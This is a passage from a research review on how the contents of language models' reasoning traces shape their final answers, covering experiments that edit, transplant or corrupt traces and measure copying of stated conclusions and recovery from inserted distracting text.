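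The replacement also has to go in the same place as the restatement it replaces. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models read worked solutions to school arithmetic problems that contained a conflicting answer. They followed the conflicting answer in 5% of cases when it was at the beginning, 1% when it was in the middle and 39% when it was at the end. The effect of a restatement could also depend on its position, although a restatement isn't an answer. One of the study's controls puts a sentence with no answer at the end ("The computation above confirms the reasoning."), and a restatement test could use a similar sentence as the replacement.

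It may seem easier to skip the editing and compare runs in which the model happened to repeat the riddle with its average run, as the advantage formula does. This works badly if the model repeats the riddle almost every time. Suppose a model repeats it in 95% of runs and gets 20% of those wrong, but only 10% of the others. Its overall error rate is

$$0.95 \times 20\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 19.5\%$$

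The advantage formula would assign the restatement 0.5 percentage points, even if it really causes 10. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be necessary for an answer and still have an advantage of zero under their measure, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway.

A related problem with deleting the restatement is that the model can write it again a few sentences later, because the riddle is still in the prompt. *Thought Branches* deals with this by resampling until the deleted content no longer comes back, then analyzing only the traces that stay free of it. That selection would be misleading for self-priming. A trace that multiplies 2 by 0.61 has to mention 0.61, so excluding every trace that mentions it also excludes the errors the experiment is about. It is safer to keep every continuation in its original condition, whatever the model goes on to write.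 This will underestimate the effect of repetition if the model often restores the restatement, but it won't create an effect that isn't there.

The experiment would need about 1,100 continuations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the error rate from 20% to 25%. *Thought Branches* used 100 continuations per cut, which would be far too few for a single question, but pooling 40 questions would give 4,000.

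### Deleting errors from translation traces

The published design closest to the deletion test comes from machine translation. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) deleted single sentences from traces, but the sentences contained errors instead of restatements. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to translate "a chick's down" into Spanish. In its trace, the model chose *plumilla* (the nib of a pen) instead of *plumón* (soft feathers), and the mistake ended up in the translation.

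They had two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, translate 100 English sentences into each of seven languages. GPT-5.2 looked for errors in the traces, and Bao and Carpuat kept an error if at least three of five runs flagged it. They then changed the trace and had the model translate again. The changes included:

- **Hedging**, which puts a warning in front of the wrong sentence that it needs checking.
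- **Removal**, which deletes the sentence and keeps everything after it.
- **Re-reasoning**, which deletes the sentence and everything after it, and has the model write the rest again.
- **Hindsight**, which replaces the whole trace with one that the model wrote after seeing a correct translation.

For German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Mandarin, the share of flagged errors that disappeared fell within these ranges:

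| Change to the trace | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0–6% | 41–60% |
| Removal | 3–7% | 47–61% |
| Re-reasoning | 50–62% | 52–70% |
| Hindsight | 72–84% | 84–89% |

In Qwen3-8B, removing a wrong sentence made almost no difference, while rewriting everything after it eliminated at least half of the errors. One explanation is redundancy. A model that chooses *plumilla* in one sentence of its trace will probably use it again in a later draft, and deleting the sentence leaves that draft in place. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) gives the same explanation for its finding that changes to a single step often had little effect on the answer. A restatement test should therefore have the model rewrite everything after the edit.

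Re-reasoning isn't a clean test of this, however, because its prompt included a description of the problem in the deleted step and an instruction not to rely on that step. The improvement could come from the description as much as from the deletion. The new traces also made Ministral's translations worse overall, by 0.07 to 0.16 on COMET, an automatic quality score, while simple removal barely changed the score.

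Ministral's results for hedging and removal are hard to interpret for another reason. Hedging leaves the wrong choice in the trace, yet it eliminated nearly as many errors as removal did. The model wrote its original translation with thinking on, but wrote the new one with thinking off and the edited trace pasted into the prompt. That change in setup alone may have eliminated some errors. Removing a correct sentence of the same length would have shown how many, but the study didn't test this.

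The flagged errors are also uncertain. Bilingual annotators confirmed 93% of them in a sample of Urdu traces but only half of those in Spanish. The count of resolved errors is probably unreliable for Urdu. It shows only one of 399 errors resolved, yet hindsight improved Qwen3-8B's COMET score by 0.107, the model's largest gain in any language.

### Sentences that repeat a résumé

Another experiment in *Thought Branches*, on hiring bias, provides some indirect evidence about restatements. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to interview the candidate. The experimenters changed only the name, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They collected 500 traces for each version of eight résumés, grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé, and let the model continue once from each sentence. From this they estimated how much the rate of "yes" decisions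 changes after the model writes a sentence from each cluster, which is the same advantage formula averaged over many traces.

In a regression, the sentences that appeared in a trace accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male names. This is consistent with bias passing through the trace, but the analysis was correlational and involved no transplants.

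The effects of individual sentences are more interesting here, because many of the sentences just repeat the prompt. For all eight résumés, the rate of "yes" rose by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points after some version of "the question is whether he should be interviewed". The question was already in the prompt, so restating it seems to matter. *Thought Branches* suggests that the sentence reminds the model that it is only deciding on an interview and can set a lower bar. However, the sentence usually begins with "But", so it often answers an objection as well as restating the question.

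There is also one case that resembles a distractor. For one résumé, the rate of "yes" fell by 5.9 points after the model wrote that the candidate is bilingual in English and Spanish, a fact that *Thought Branches* describes as unrelated to the job. The phrase "Okay, let's see", which has no content, came with changes of −1.6, −1.2 and +2.0 points for three résumés, so a change of about two points could easily be noise. The 5.9-point drop is larger, but it is the most negative result among 256 clusters, and some result would look extreme by chance. The experimenters had also picked résumés on which the model was undecided, where a small influence is most likely to change the decision.

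## Why the answer follows what the trace concludes

In most of the transplant experiments, the new prompt lacked the cue but didn't contradict the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* tested stale traces that did contradict the new prompt, and the model usually followed the trace.

### When the evidence and the trace disagree

The questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets in which the model has to combine facts from different paragraphs. For each question, the researchers made a second version of the supporting paragraphs, replacing the correct answer throughout with another of the same type. In one pair, the edited version changes Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. They kept a pair only if another model, reading each version separately, gave the answer that version supports. This left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.

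The model under test then wrote a trace from each version. The researchers kept the pair only if each trace stated its own version's answer and not the other one. Each conflict combines one version of the evidence with the trace written from the other version. The two conflicts are $(E_0, r_1)$ and $(E_1, r_0)$, where $E_0$ is the original evidence, $E_1$ is the edited evidence, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the traces written from them.

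In the setup called continuation, the prompt contains the question and the evidence, the stored trace fills the model's own reasoning section, and the model has to answer immediately. The models answered the conflicts as follows:

| Model | HotpotQA, follows trace | HotpotQA, follows evidence | MuSiQue, follows trace | MuSiQue, follows evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 9.7% | 82.6% | 5.2% |
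| Qwen3-8B | 72.4% | 13.4% | 87.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2% | 14.1% | 79.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.6% | 21.5% | 73.9% | 18.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.4% | 24.0% | 82.6% | 11.8% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 77.6% | 13.6% | 75.8% | 9.5% |

The remaining answers matched neither version or both.

The models could usually answer from the evidence alone. With no trace, gpt-oss-20b got 92.0% of the HotpotQA questions right, Gemma4-E4B 88.1% and Qwen3-14B 80.6%. With a stale trace in the reasoning section, they gave the answer that the same evidence supported only 24.0%, 13.6% and 14.1% of the time, respectively.

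In half of the conflicts, the stale trace states the real-world answer, so the models may follow it because they remember that answer from training. In the other half, the evidence is genuine and the trace states the invented answer, so memory can't explain why the models still followed the trace in 60–75% of these conflicts on HotpotQA and 69–85% on MuSiQue.

The setup makes the model more likely to follow the trace, partly because the model has no chance to reason further. The trace influences the answer much less if the model answers in a separate request or reasons afresh, which a later section covers. The traces were also short, averaging 68 tokens for Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA, and the Qwen3 models wrote them as numbered steps, as instructed, instead of using their built-in thinking mode. A trace of several thousand tokens, with doubts and rejected answers, could have a different effect.

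### Which part of the trace matters

The same study edited traces for the original questions, where the prompt contains distractor paragraphs as well as the supporting ones. The table shows how often two of the models gave exactly the right answer, depending on what was in the reasoning section:

| Reasoning section | HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-4B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
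|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 48.0% | 53.1% | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Only its final line | 46.0% | 52.2% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| Everything except its final line | 42.1% | 50.2% | 21.4% | 32.2% |
| No trace | 41.8% | 43.7% | 18.2% | 25.6% |
| A trace for another question | 7.2% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Keeping only the final line of the trace gives accuracy within 2.0 points of the full trace. Without the final line, Qwen3-4B loses almost all of the trace's benefit on HotpotQA and most of it on MuSiQue, while Qwen3-14B keeps about two thirds of it on both datasets. Earlier lines often contain the answer too, or come close enough for the larger model to infer it.

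The last row is surprising because the prompt still contains all the evidence. Like a distractor, a trace for another question is irrelevant to this one, and it does far more harm than having no trace. However, such a trace normally ends with an answer to its own question, and the models may have repeated that answer.

In another test, using questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers changed only the correct answer in the trace, replacing it with the title of a distractor paragraph. Across the four Qwen3 models and both datasets, 39.9–63.6% of the answers became wrong, and in 27.5–41.8% of cases the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting the reasoning step most similar to a supporting sentence made only 5–16% of answers wrong, and paraphrasing the trace made about 1–5% wrong. Changing the stated answer therefore affects the model's answer much more than deleting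 that step or rewording the trace.

These are all interventions, since the experimenters changed the trace and kept the prompt the same. They also varied when they removed the distractors from the prompt. Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of the MuSiQue questions correctly when the distractor paragraphs were present throughout. Removing them before the model wrote its trace raised accuracy by 12 points, to 47.0%, while removing them afterward raised it by only 4.5 points, to 39.5%.

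The pattern is even stronger in the other models that nearly always wrote a trace. On MuSiQue, late removal recovered 24% of the loss for Qwen3-4B, 28% for Gemma4-E4B and 10% for Qwen3-14B. It recovered more in models that often left the trace empty, with 73% for Qwen3-32B, which left 39% of its traces empty, and 59% for Qwen3.5-4B, which left 61% empty. This is only a correlation across models, but we would expect it if distractors do much of their harm through the trace.

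That supports the third premise of the self-priming argument, that the trace itself influences the answer. It is little evidence about the fifth, that a bare restatement is enough. A trace written among distractors may pick the wrong paragraph, miss a fact or reach a wrong conclusion, and any of these errors would stay in the trace after the distractors are removed. The strongest effects in the study come from stated answers. In the fruit question, the equivalent is a trace that ends with "so there is 1 fruit", whereas a restatement of the riddle gives the model no number of fruits to follow.

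### Copying the last number

One way a conclusion could determine the answer is plain copying. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested this on three small instruction-tuned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Liu put worked solutions to school arithmetic problems into the model's response, changed some of the numbers, added the marker that comes before a final answer, and let the model write the answer. The problems were ones that the model had solved correctly before. For two of the models, accuracy was:

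| Solution in the response | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate numbers wrong, final answer right | 100% | 99.1% |
| Intermediate numbers wrong, final answer wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Intermediate numbers right, final answer wrong | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Intermediate numbers right, cut off before the final answer | 39.9% | 18.3% |
| No solution | 10.6% | 1.9% |

The rows cover slightly different subsets of the problems. Qwen could finish about 40% of the solutions when it had to, usually by doing one more calculation, but when a wrong answer was already there, it copied that answer instead.

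Liu then varied the wording around the wrong number. The solution kept its correct answer, and one more sentence containing a wrong number X followed it:

| Wording of the added sentence | Qwen2.5-1.5B answers X | Llama-3.2-1B answers X |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore, the answer is X" | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "But wait, actually it should be X" | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| X alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note: X" | 20.6% | 33.9% |

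This is probably the closest published comparison between a conclusion and a neutral mention. The number and its position are the same in every row, but when the sentence presented the number as the answer, Qwen copied it four times as often and Llama more than twice as often.

The neutral note still lowered accuracy. Another of Liu's conditions, which added a sentence without a number, serves as a baseline. Llama solved 97.8% of the problems with that filler and 65.2% with the note, so mentioning a number lowered its accuracy by about 33 points. Qwen solved 78.2% with the filler and 78.8% with the note, so either sentence lowered its accuracy by about the same amount, although its wrong answers after a note were nearly all X.

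Llama's result is a hint that a neutral mention can mislead a model, but it differs from self-priming in two ways. X was a new number, whereas a restated distractor is already in the prompt. When Liu instead used a number from an earlier step of the solution, Llama gave it as the answer only 25% of the time, compared with around 90% for new numbers. (Qwen still did so 86% of the time.)

X also came immediately before the answer, while models typically restate the prompt at the start of a trace. Position makes a large difference. When Liu shuffled the steps of correct solutions and moved the step containing the answer, Qwen's accuracy was 61% with that step at the front, 69% with it three quarters of the way through, and 99% with it at the end. If copying were the only mechanism, restating the riddle early would have little effect on the answer, and repeating it just before the answer would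 be more likely to mislead the model.

Larger models also copied less. Even with the wording "the answer is X", Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong number only 9.5% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on the number. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs did so 70.6% of the time. Liu tested the neutral note only on the two smallest models, so its effect on larger ones is unknown.

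Liu also switched off some of the models' attention heads, the units that weigh earlier tokens. In Llama, switching off the five heads that attended most to the answer lowered accuracy from 99% to 79%, while switching off five random heads had no effect. In Qwen, switching off the top five heads had no effect, and it took 17 to bring accuracy down to about half, so the function seems to be spread across more heads.

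When the three models wrote their own solutions, their final answers matched the last number they had written in 96–97% of cases, and in 91–96% of the cases where the answer was wrong. Liu takes the second figure as a sign of copying, arguing that if the models calculated their answers, their errors would be scattered over other numbers. But this is only a correlation, and a model that miscalculates, writes the wrong result and then reports it would produce the same match.

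### Words without an argument

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found that a trace is still useful after its stated conclusion is removed, at least on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the conclusion isn't all that matters. Using models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, they had one model write a chain of thought, put it into the context of the same or another model, and asked for the answer.

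Wang and Wei then scrambled the text. In one configuration, accuracy was 49.9% without a chain of thought and 84.2% with it. Shuffling the sentences barely changed this (83.5%). Shuffling all the words lowered it to 69.6%, which is still about 20 points better than nothing. When they cut the text into blocks of three words and shuffled only the blocks, accuracy was 78.3%. Keeping three words together therefore recovered

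$$\frac{78.3 - 69.6}{83.5 - 69.6} = 0.63$$

of the difference between shuffled words and shuffled sentences. They call their explanation "local co-occurrence activation", meaning that most of the benefit comes from which words are in the text and which words are next to each other.

Removing every sentence that declared an answer made little or no difference. When Wang and Wei cut more and more from the end of the text, accuracy declined steadily, with no sudden drop where the conclusion would have been. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, accuracy fell, but the models chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time.

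The final-line result for Qwen3-4B looks different, but the tasks differ too. The answer to a short factual question is a particular name, which may appear only once or twice in a short trace. In a multiple-choice question, the options are already in the prompt, and a long discussion contains many words that favor one of them. Qwen3-14B's results fit this reading. It did well with the final line alone and nearly as well without it, so a stated conclusion can be sufficient for the answer without being necessary.

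The shuffled text is relevant to self-priming because it contains no argument. If words in random order can change an answer, the words of a restated riddle might too. However, the shuffled words came from a model that had already worked out an answer, so they reflect its conclusion even out of order. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so relevant vocabulary alone isn't enough. Neither condition tests words that merely repeat a distractor.

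Wang and Wei intervened on one model's internal state as well as on the text. While the model read shuffled words, they replaced its activations with those from the version in three-word blocks. Doing this in layers 4 to 12 recovered most of the difference in how strongly the model favored the correct answer, while later layers recovered much less. This suggests that the model combines neighboring words early in its processing. They also found that most of the relevant words in two of the three datasets sit in runs of three or fewer, but this only describes the text and doesn't show that the model uses those runs.

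### Attention from the answer to the trace

A model's attention while it writes the answer offers a more direct view of what it draws on, though not necessarily of what causes the answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, measured it in three small reasoning models on school arithmetic. For answer token $i$, they calculated the average position in the trace that it attends to:

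$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} t_j \tilde{P}_{ij}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the trace, $t_j$ is the position of token $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\tilde{P}_{ij}$ is the share of answer token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. In correct solutions, $y_i$ tends to move steadily from the beginning of the trace toward the end as the model writes its answer. Attention also returns to a few key passages, such as the constraints of the problem, the plan and the conclusion. In wrong solutions, attention is more scattered.

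Three annotators looked for this pattern in 200 solutions by R1-Distill-Llama-8B and agreed on 197. Of the 162 solutions with the pattern, 159 were correct, compared with 12 of the 35 without it. In a second sample with 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, the pattern appeared in 48 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones.

The correlation is strong, but scattered attention may result from a bad trace rather than cause the wrong answer. A trace with several abandoned attempts gives the answer no orderly sequence to follow. One published example separates the two, because its trace, though long and full of "wait", reaches the correct result, yet the attention is scattered and the answer is wrong. So answers don't always follow what the trace concludes, particularly if the trace is messy.

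Chen and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. They calculated the vector from the difference between correct solutions with well-ordered attention and wrong solutions with poorly ordered attention. On GSM8K, it raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy from 85.8% to 88.4%, the largest gain on that dataset. But the same method reached 87.5% without using attention to select the solutions, so that selection added only 0.9 points. Because the two groups also differ in correctness, the vector may capture other differences between right and wrong solutions. The result is therefore weak evidence that the attention pattern itself makes the answer correct.

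*Lost in the Noise* also found only a correlation between extra attention to distractors and wrong answers. The attention could have caused the errors, but a model that is already using the 61% in a calculation would attend to it anyway. The study didn't change the attention to see whether the answer changed.

### The format objection

*The Last Word Often Wins* questions the conclusion, which researchers often draw from experiments that edit traces, that a step did important reasoning if damaging it makes the answer wrong. The worked solutions in popular datasets end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so damaging the last part of a solution also damages the stated answer.

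The study tested this with Qwen 2.5-3B on school arithmetic. Corrupting the last third of the solutions lowered accuracy by 76 points. With the answer line removed from the same solutions and the reasoning left intact, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The largest drop, about 6 points, then came from corrupting the middle.

The objection implies that the last line may matter in the Qwen3 models' final-line result because it contains the answer, not because the reasoning happens there. This doesn't undermine the conflict experiment, which requires traces that state an answer and measures whether the model follows it. But neither result can be used as evidence that the final steps contribute most to the reasoning or that the earlier steps contribute nothing.

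The models do calculate as they write. When stopped after the first step of its own solution and asked for an answer, Qwen 2.5-3B was right 2% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 27% after three steps and 56% with the complete solution. The model needs those steps to produce an answer, but once an answer is in the text, it tends to use that answer.

A test that crosses the quality of the reasoning with the final answer line makes this clear. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B:

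| Solution in the context | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning, right answer line | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong reasoning, right answer line | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right reasoning, wrong answer line | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong reasoning, wrong answer line | 2% | 4.7% |

The answer line matters most, but correct reasoning gives some protection when the line is wrong.

Even granting the objection, models do follow a wrong answer at the end of a correct solution, though how often varies greatly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, gave the wrong final answer in 98% of cases, Qwen 2.5-3B in 63%, Qwen3-14B in 48%, Phi-4 in 30% and Qwen 2.5-32B in only 1%. Size isn't the only factor, since Qwen 2.5-14B did so in 6% of cases, far less often than Qwen3-14B or Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters. The effect can also appear before developers train a model to follow instructions,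 since the base version of Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 90% of the time.

In one test, where a wrong answer replaced the correct one in the trace, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time. In Liu's experiment, which left the correct answer in place and added a wrong one after it, the same model gave a wrong final number only 9.5% of the time. A model may be better at rejecting a wrong conclusion when the right one is also written down.

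The 59% also depended on where the wrong answer was. When the experimenter moved it to a "Context:" header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. So a wrong answer that the model rarely follows at the start of the prompt can mislead it at the end of a solution. This is a reason to take self-priming seriously, because restating material from the prompt also puts it closer to the final answer. But the experiment moved a stated answer, so moving the 61% might not have the same effect.

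The 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B is far below the 66–74% of conflicts in which Qwen3-32B followed stale traces. The models and tasks differ, but the kind of trace may also explain the gap. In the arithmetic test, the correct steps contradict the wrong last line, which a capable model can detect. In a stale trace, every step supports the conclusion, and only the evidence in the prompt contradicts it. A larger model may detect a conclusion that doesn't follow from its own reasoning but still fail to check that reasoning against the prompt.

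## When models recover from a wrong turn in the trace

In most of the experiments with stale traces and wrong answer lines, the model had to answer at once. A model that can keep reasoning may notice a mistake and go back. Long traces depend on this. If each step is right with probability $p$ and the model never corrects a mistake, all $n$ steps are right with probability $p^n$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this to calculate the number of steps after which the chance of success drops to one half:

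$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 50% chance of making at least one mistake in 69 steps. Many reasoning traces are longer than that, so models must be correcting some of their mistakes. Two studies tested how well they do this by inserting bad text into traces, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### A bad start

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. The researchers put unhelpful text at the very beginning of the trace and let the model continue. They used four kinds of text:

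- Uninformative text was filler that the researchers wrote by hand, such as "Let me break this down step by step".
- Irrelevant text came from a trace that a model had written for another question.
- Misdirecting text came from a trace for a slightly altered version of the question, which asked for $p(6)$ instead of $p(8)$, for instance.
- Incorrect text was a small model's failed attempt at the right question.

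They also made shorter versions of the irrelevant and misdirecting texts, the shortest being the first 10%.

When the researchers asked whether an irrelevant text addressed the question, most models judged it correctly, and the large ones were nearly perfect. But the same text greatly reduced accuracy when it appeared in a model's own trace. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. With the 10% version of the irrelevant text, the smallest model was about 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. In two other model families, larger models also did no better than smaller ones, or did worse.

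The researchers read 30 failures and 30 successes of the 70-billion-parameter model with this short text. In 28 of the failures, the model kept working on the other question. It questioned itself at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but only about details of the wrong problem. In 16 of the successes, it noticed during the trace that it was on the wrong question. In nine others, it returned to the right question only in its final response, and in the remaining five it guessed correctly.

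*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a pattern similar to those nine cases. Models often answered correctly after an error was inserted into the trace, even though the rest of the trace remained wrong.

### One bad step in a good trace

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each on its own traces that had led to the right answer. They cut each trace after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, changed the text before the cut, and let the model continue eight times.

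Six of the seven changes affected only the last step, which was usually a paragraph. The new text was a correct step by another model, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, the opening sentence of an unrelated trace, or the original step with random characters mixed in. The seventh change paraphrased the whole trace up to the cut.

Most models recovered nearly every time. In one example, the problem is about a two-digit number and the inserted paragraph is about the US government's power to end slavery. The model writes, "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War", and returns to the number. QwQ-32B's accuracy on logic problems was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between each wrong step and the next. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

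Recovery made the traces longer. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened them by an average of 229%, not counting the paragraph itself. Two models raised that average with increases of more than 600%, and the median increase was 158%. Inserting a wrong step led to a median increase of only 16%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even when the inserted step was correct, so at least for this model, the interruption seems to matter more than its content.

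### Why the two studies disagree

Von Recum and colleagues call the earlier design less realistic because it doesn't use the model's own reasoning about the question. But the two designs also differ in several other ways. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) uses a design that falls between them, which helps to separate these differences.

| Study | Where the text goes | Length of inserted text | Questions |
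|---|---|---|---|
| *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* | Start | Up to a whole trace | Five datasets, with no requirement that the models could solve them |
| von Recum and colleagues | After 10–90% of the trace | One step, except for paraphrases | Solved by every model |
| Li and Goyal | Start, or after 20–80% of the trace | The first 20% of another trace | Solved by every model in all eight attempts |

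Li and Goyal tested 15 models. They interrupted each trace with "Wait. Let me think" and the beginning of a trace that the same model had written for a different question. On average, the models still solved 74.9% of the math problems, and 59.1% of the coding problems in a similar test. The position of the interruption made a large difference, as the math results for six of the models show:

| Model | Start | After 20% | After 40% | After 60% | After 80% |
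|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 44.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 48.5% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 21.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.0% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 81.0% | 82.5% |

The R1 models reproduce both of the conflicting results. At the start of the trace, the largest model recovers least often, as in the study of unhelpful thoughts. After 60% of the trace, it recovers most often, which matches von Recum and colleagues' finding that larger models are more robust. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model recovers most often at every point, but its lead is much smaller later in the trace.

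Models tend to begin a trace by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suspected that this was why they recovered better from interruptions a fifth of the way through than from interruptions at the start. They repeated the test but kept the first paragraph of the original trace in front of the distracting text. For interruptions at the start, this raised the average from 56% to 84.5%. R1-Qwen-32B went from 21.0% to 74.5%.

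This supports Hao and colleagues' idea that an echo of the question helps a model stay on task. However, the repeated test seems to have differed from the original in some other way. A trace cut after 80% already contains its first paragraph, so keeping that paragraph should change nothing. Yet Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 95.5% to 66.0% at that position. The same unknown difference may explain some of the improvement at the start.

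The length of the inserted text probably matters too. Von Recum and colleagues' unrelated opening is a single sentence, which gives the model little to continue. But lengthening text that is already long has only a small effect. When Li and Goyal doubled the inserted text from 20% to 40% of a trace, the average over the same four positions fell from about 51% to 47% on a harder set of questions.

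Which model had written the distracting text mattered less, since recovery rates were similar for the tested model's own text and other models' text. QwQ-32B, for instance, recovered 79.7% of the time from its own text and 77.8% of the time from other models' text.

The choice of questions also explains part of the disagreement, because a model can detect the interruption, return to the question and still get it wrong. QwQ-32B's rate was 62.6% on questions that each model could solve at least some of the time and 79.7% on questions that every model always solved.

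Von Recum and colleagues left out hard problems, where natural mistakes are probably more common. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looked at failures that arose without any intervention. Reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of them on MATH-500, and ordinary models from 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a logic test, ordinary models recovered more often than reasoning models.

Finally, von Recum and colleagues' main score is generous. They count a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations are right. If each continuation is right with a probability of 80%, the chance of this is

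$$\sum_{k=5}^{8} \binom{8}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{8-k} \approx 0.94$$

A model that gets one in five continuations wrong can therefore score 94%.

### The model that continues

Recovery depends more on the model that continues the trace than on the model that started it. Von Recum and colleagues had models take over each other's traces after an intervention. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1% of problems when it continued the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model succeeded on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, only slightly better than the 65.3% it reached when continuing its own.

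Yet a high score on ordinary benchmarks doesn't guarantee recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best math average of the 15 models Li and Goyal tested, at 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

Training seems to partly explain how often models recover. Li and Goyal trained small models on traces from three larger ones, using only traces that reached correct answers. The small models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's traces recovered less often than the others. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correctly answering problems it attempts itself, then raised their recovery rates by 15 to 29 percentage points. Li and Goyal suggest that it helps because the model encounters its own failed attempts during training.

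### Expressions of doubt

Models often write something like "Wait" or "let me check" just before they recover. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to identify sentences that express doubt about the preceding reasoning. These made up 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed traces. The share rose sharply after most interventions and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that reached the right answer.

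Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The paraphrased text was more assertive, with doubt in only 6.8% of its sentences, and the models continued in the same style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. Seven of the nine models wrote traces 22% to 62% shorter, while the other two wrote more than three times as much. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it was supposed to preserve the reasoning.

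Von Recum and colleagues conclude that losing their doubt made the models less accurate. That is plausible, but paraphrasing changes everything before the cut, while the other interventions change one step. Some paraphrases also altered the content. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, rated 7% of the math paraphrases and 8% of the logic paraphrases as not equivalent to the original.

Von Recum and colleagues tested the effect of doubt more directly by appending "Wait" after each intervention on the logic problems. When the intervention was an unrelated opening after 10% of the trace, the share of problems on which the models recovered rose by 20.5 percentage points. It rose by only 3.0 points after a paraphrase and 0.9 points after a wrong step at the same position. The small gain after paraphrases suggests that missing doubt may not be the main problem with them, though there was less room for improvement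 in these two cases, and a single word may be too little to restore a cautious style.

The study of unhelpful thoughts ran a similar test with the phrase "But wait, let me think again." The phrase raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect texts and full-length misdirecting texts, and by 2 to 13 points after the other inserted texts. Even with it, the models' accuracy after incorrect and full-length misdirecting texts was at most about half their accuracy without any inserted text. An instruction in the prompt to look out for mistakes changed accuracy by only −5 to +2 points.

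Inserting expressions of uncertainty also helps models that haven't had reasoning training. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), it steered four such models away from wrong paths. The models seldom detected their errors without this help, and solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when they had the error's location.

A model may contain information about an error that it never expresses. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether a trace was correct. The classifier scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when asked, the models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. Yuan and colleagues couldn't use the internal signal to repair the errors, so detecting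 a mistake and correcting it appear to be separate abilities.

### Mistakes that are hard to see

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed digits in the results of correct traces, a much subtler error than a paragraph about slavery in a math problem. They put each altered trace in a model's prompt with the words "Below is your previous thought" and had the model solve the problem again.

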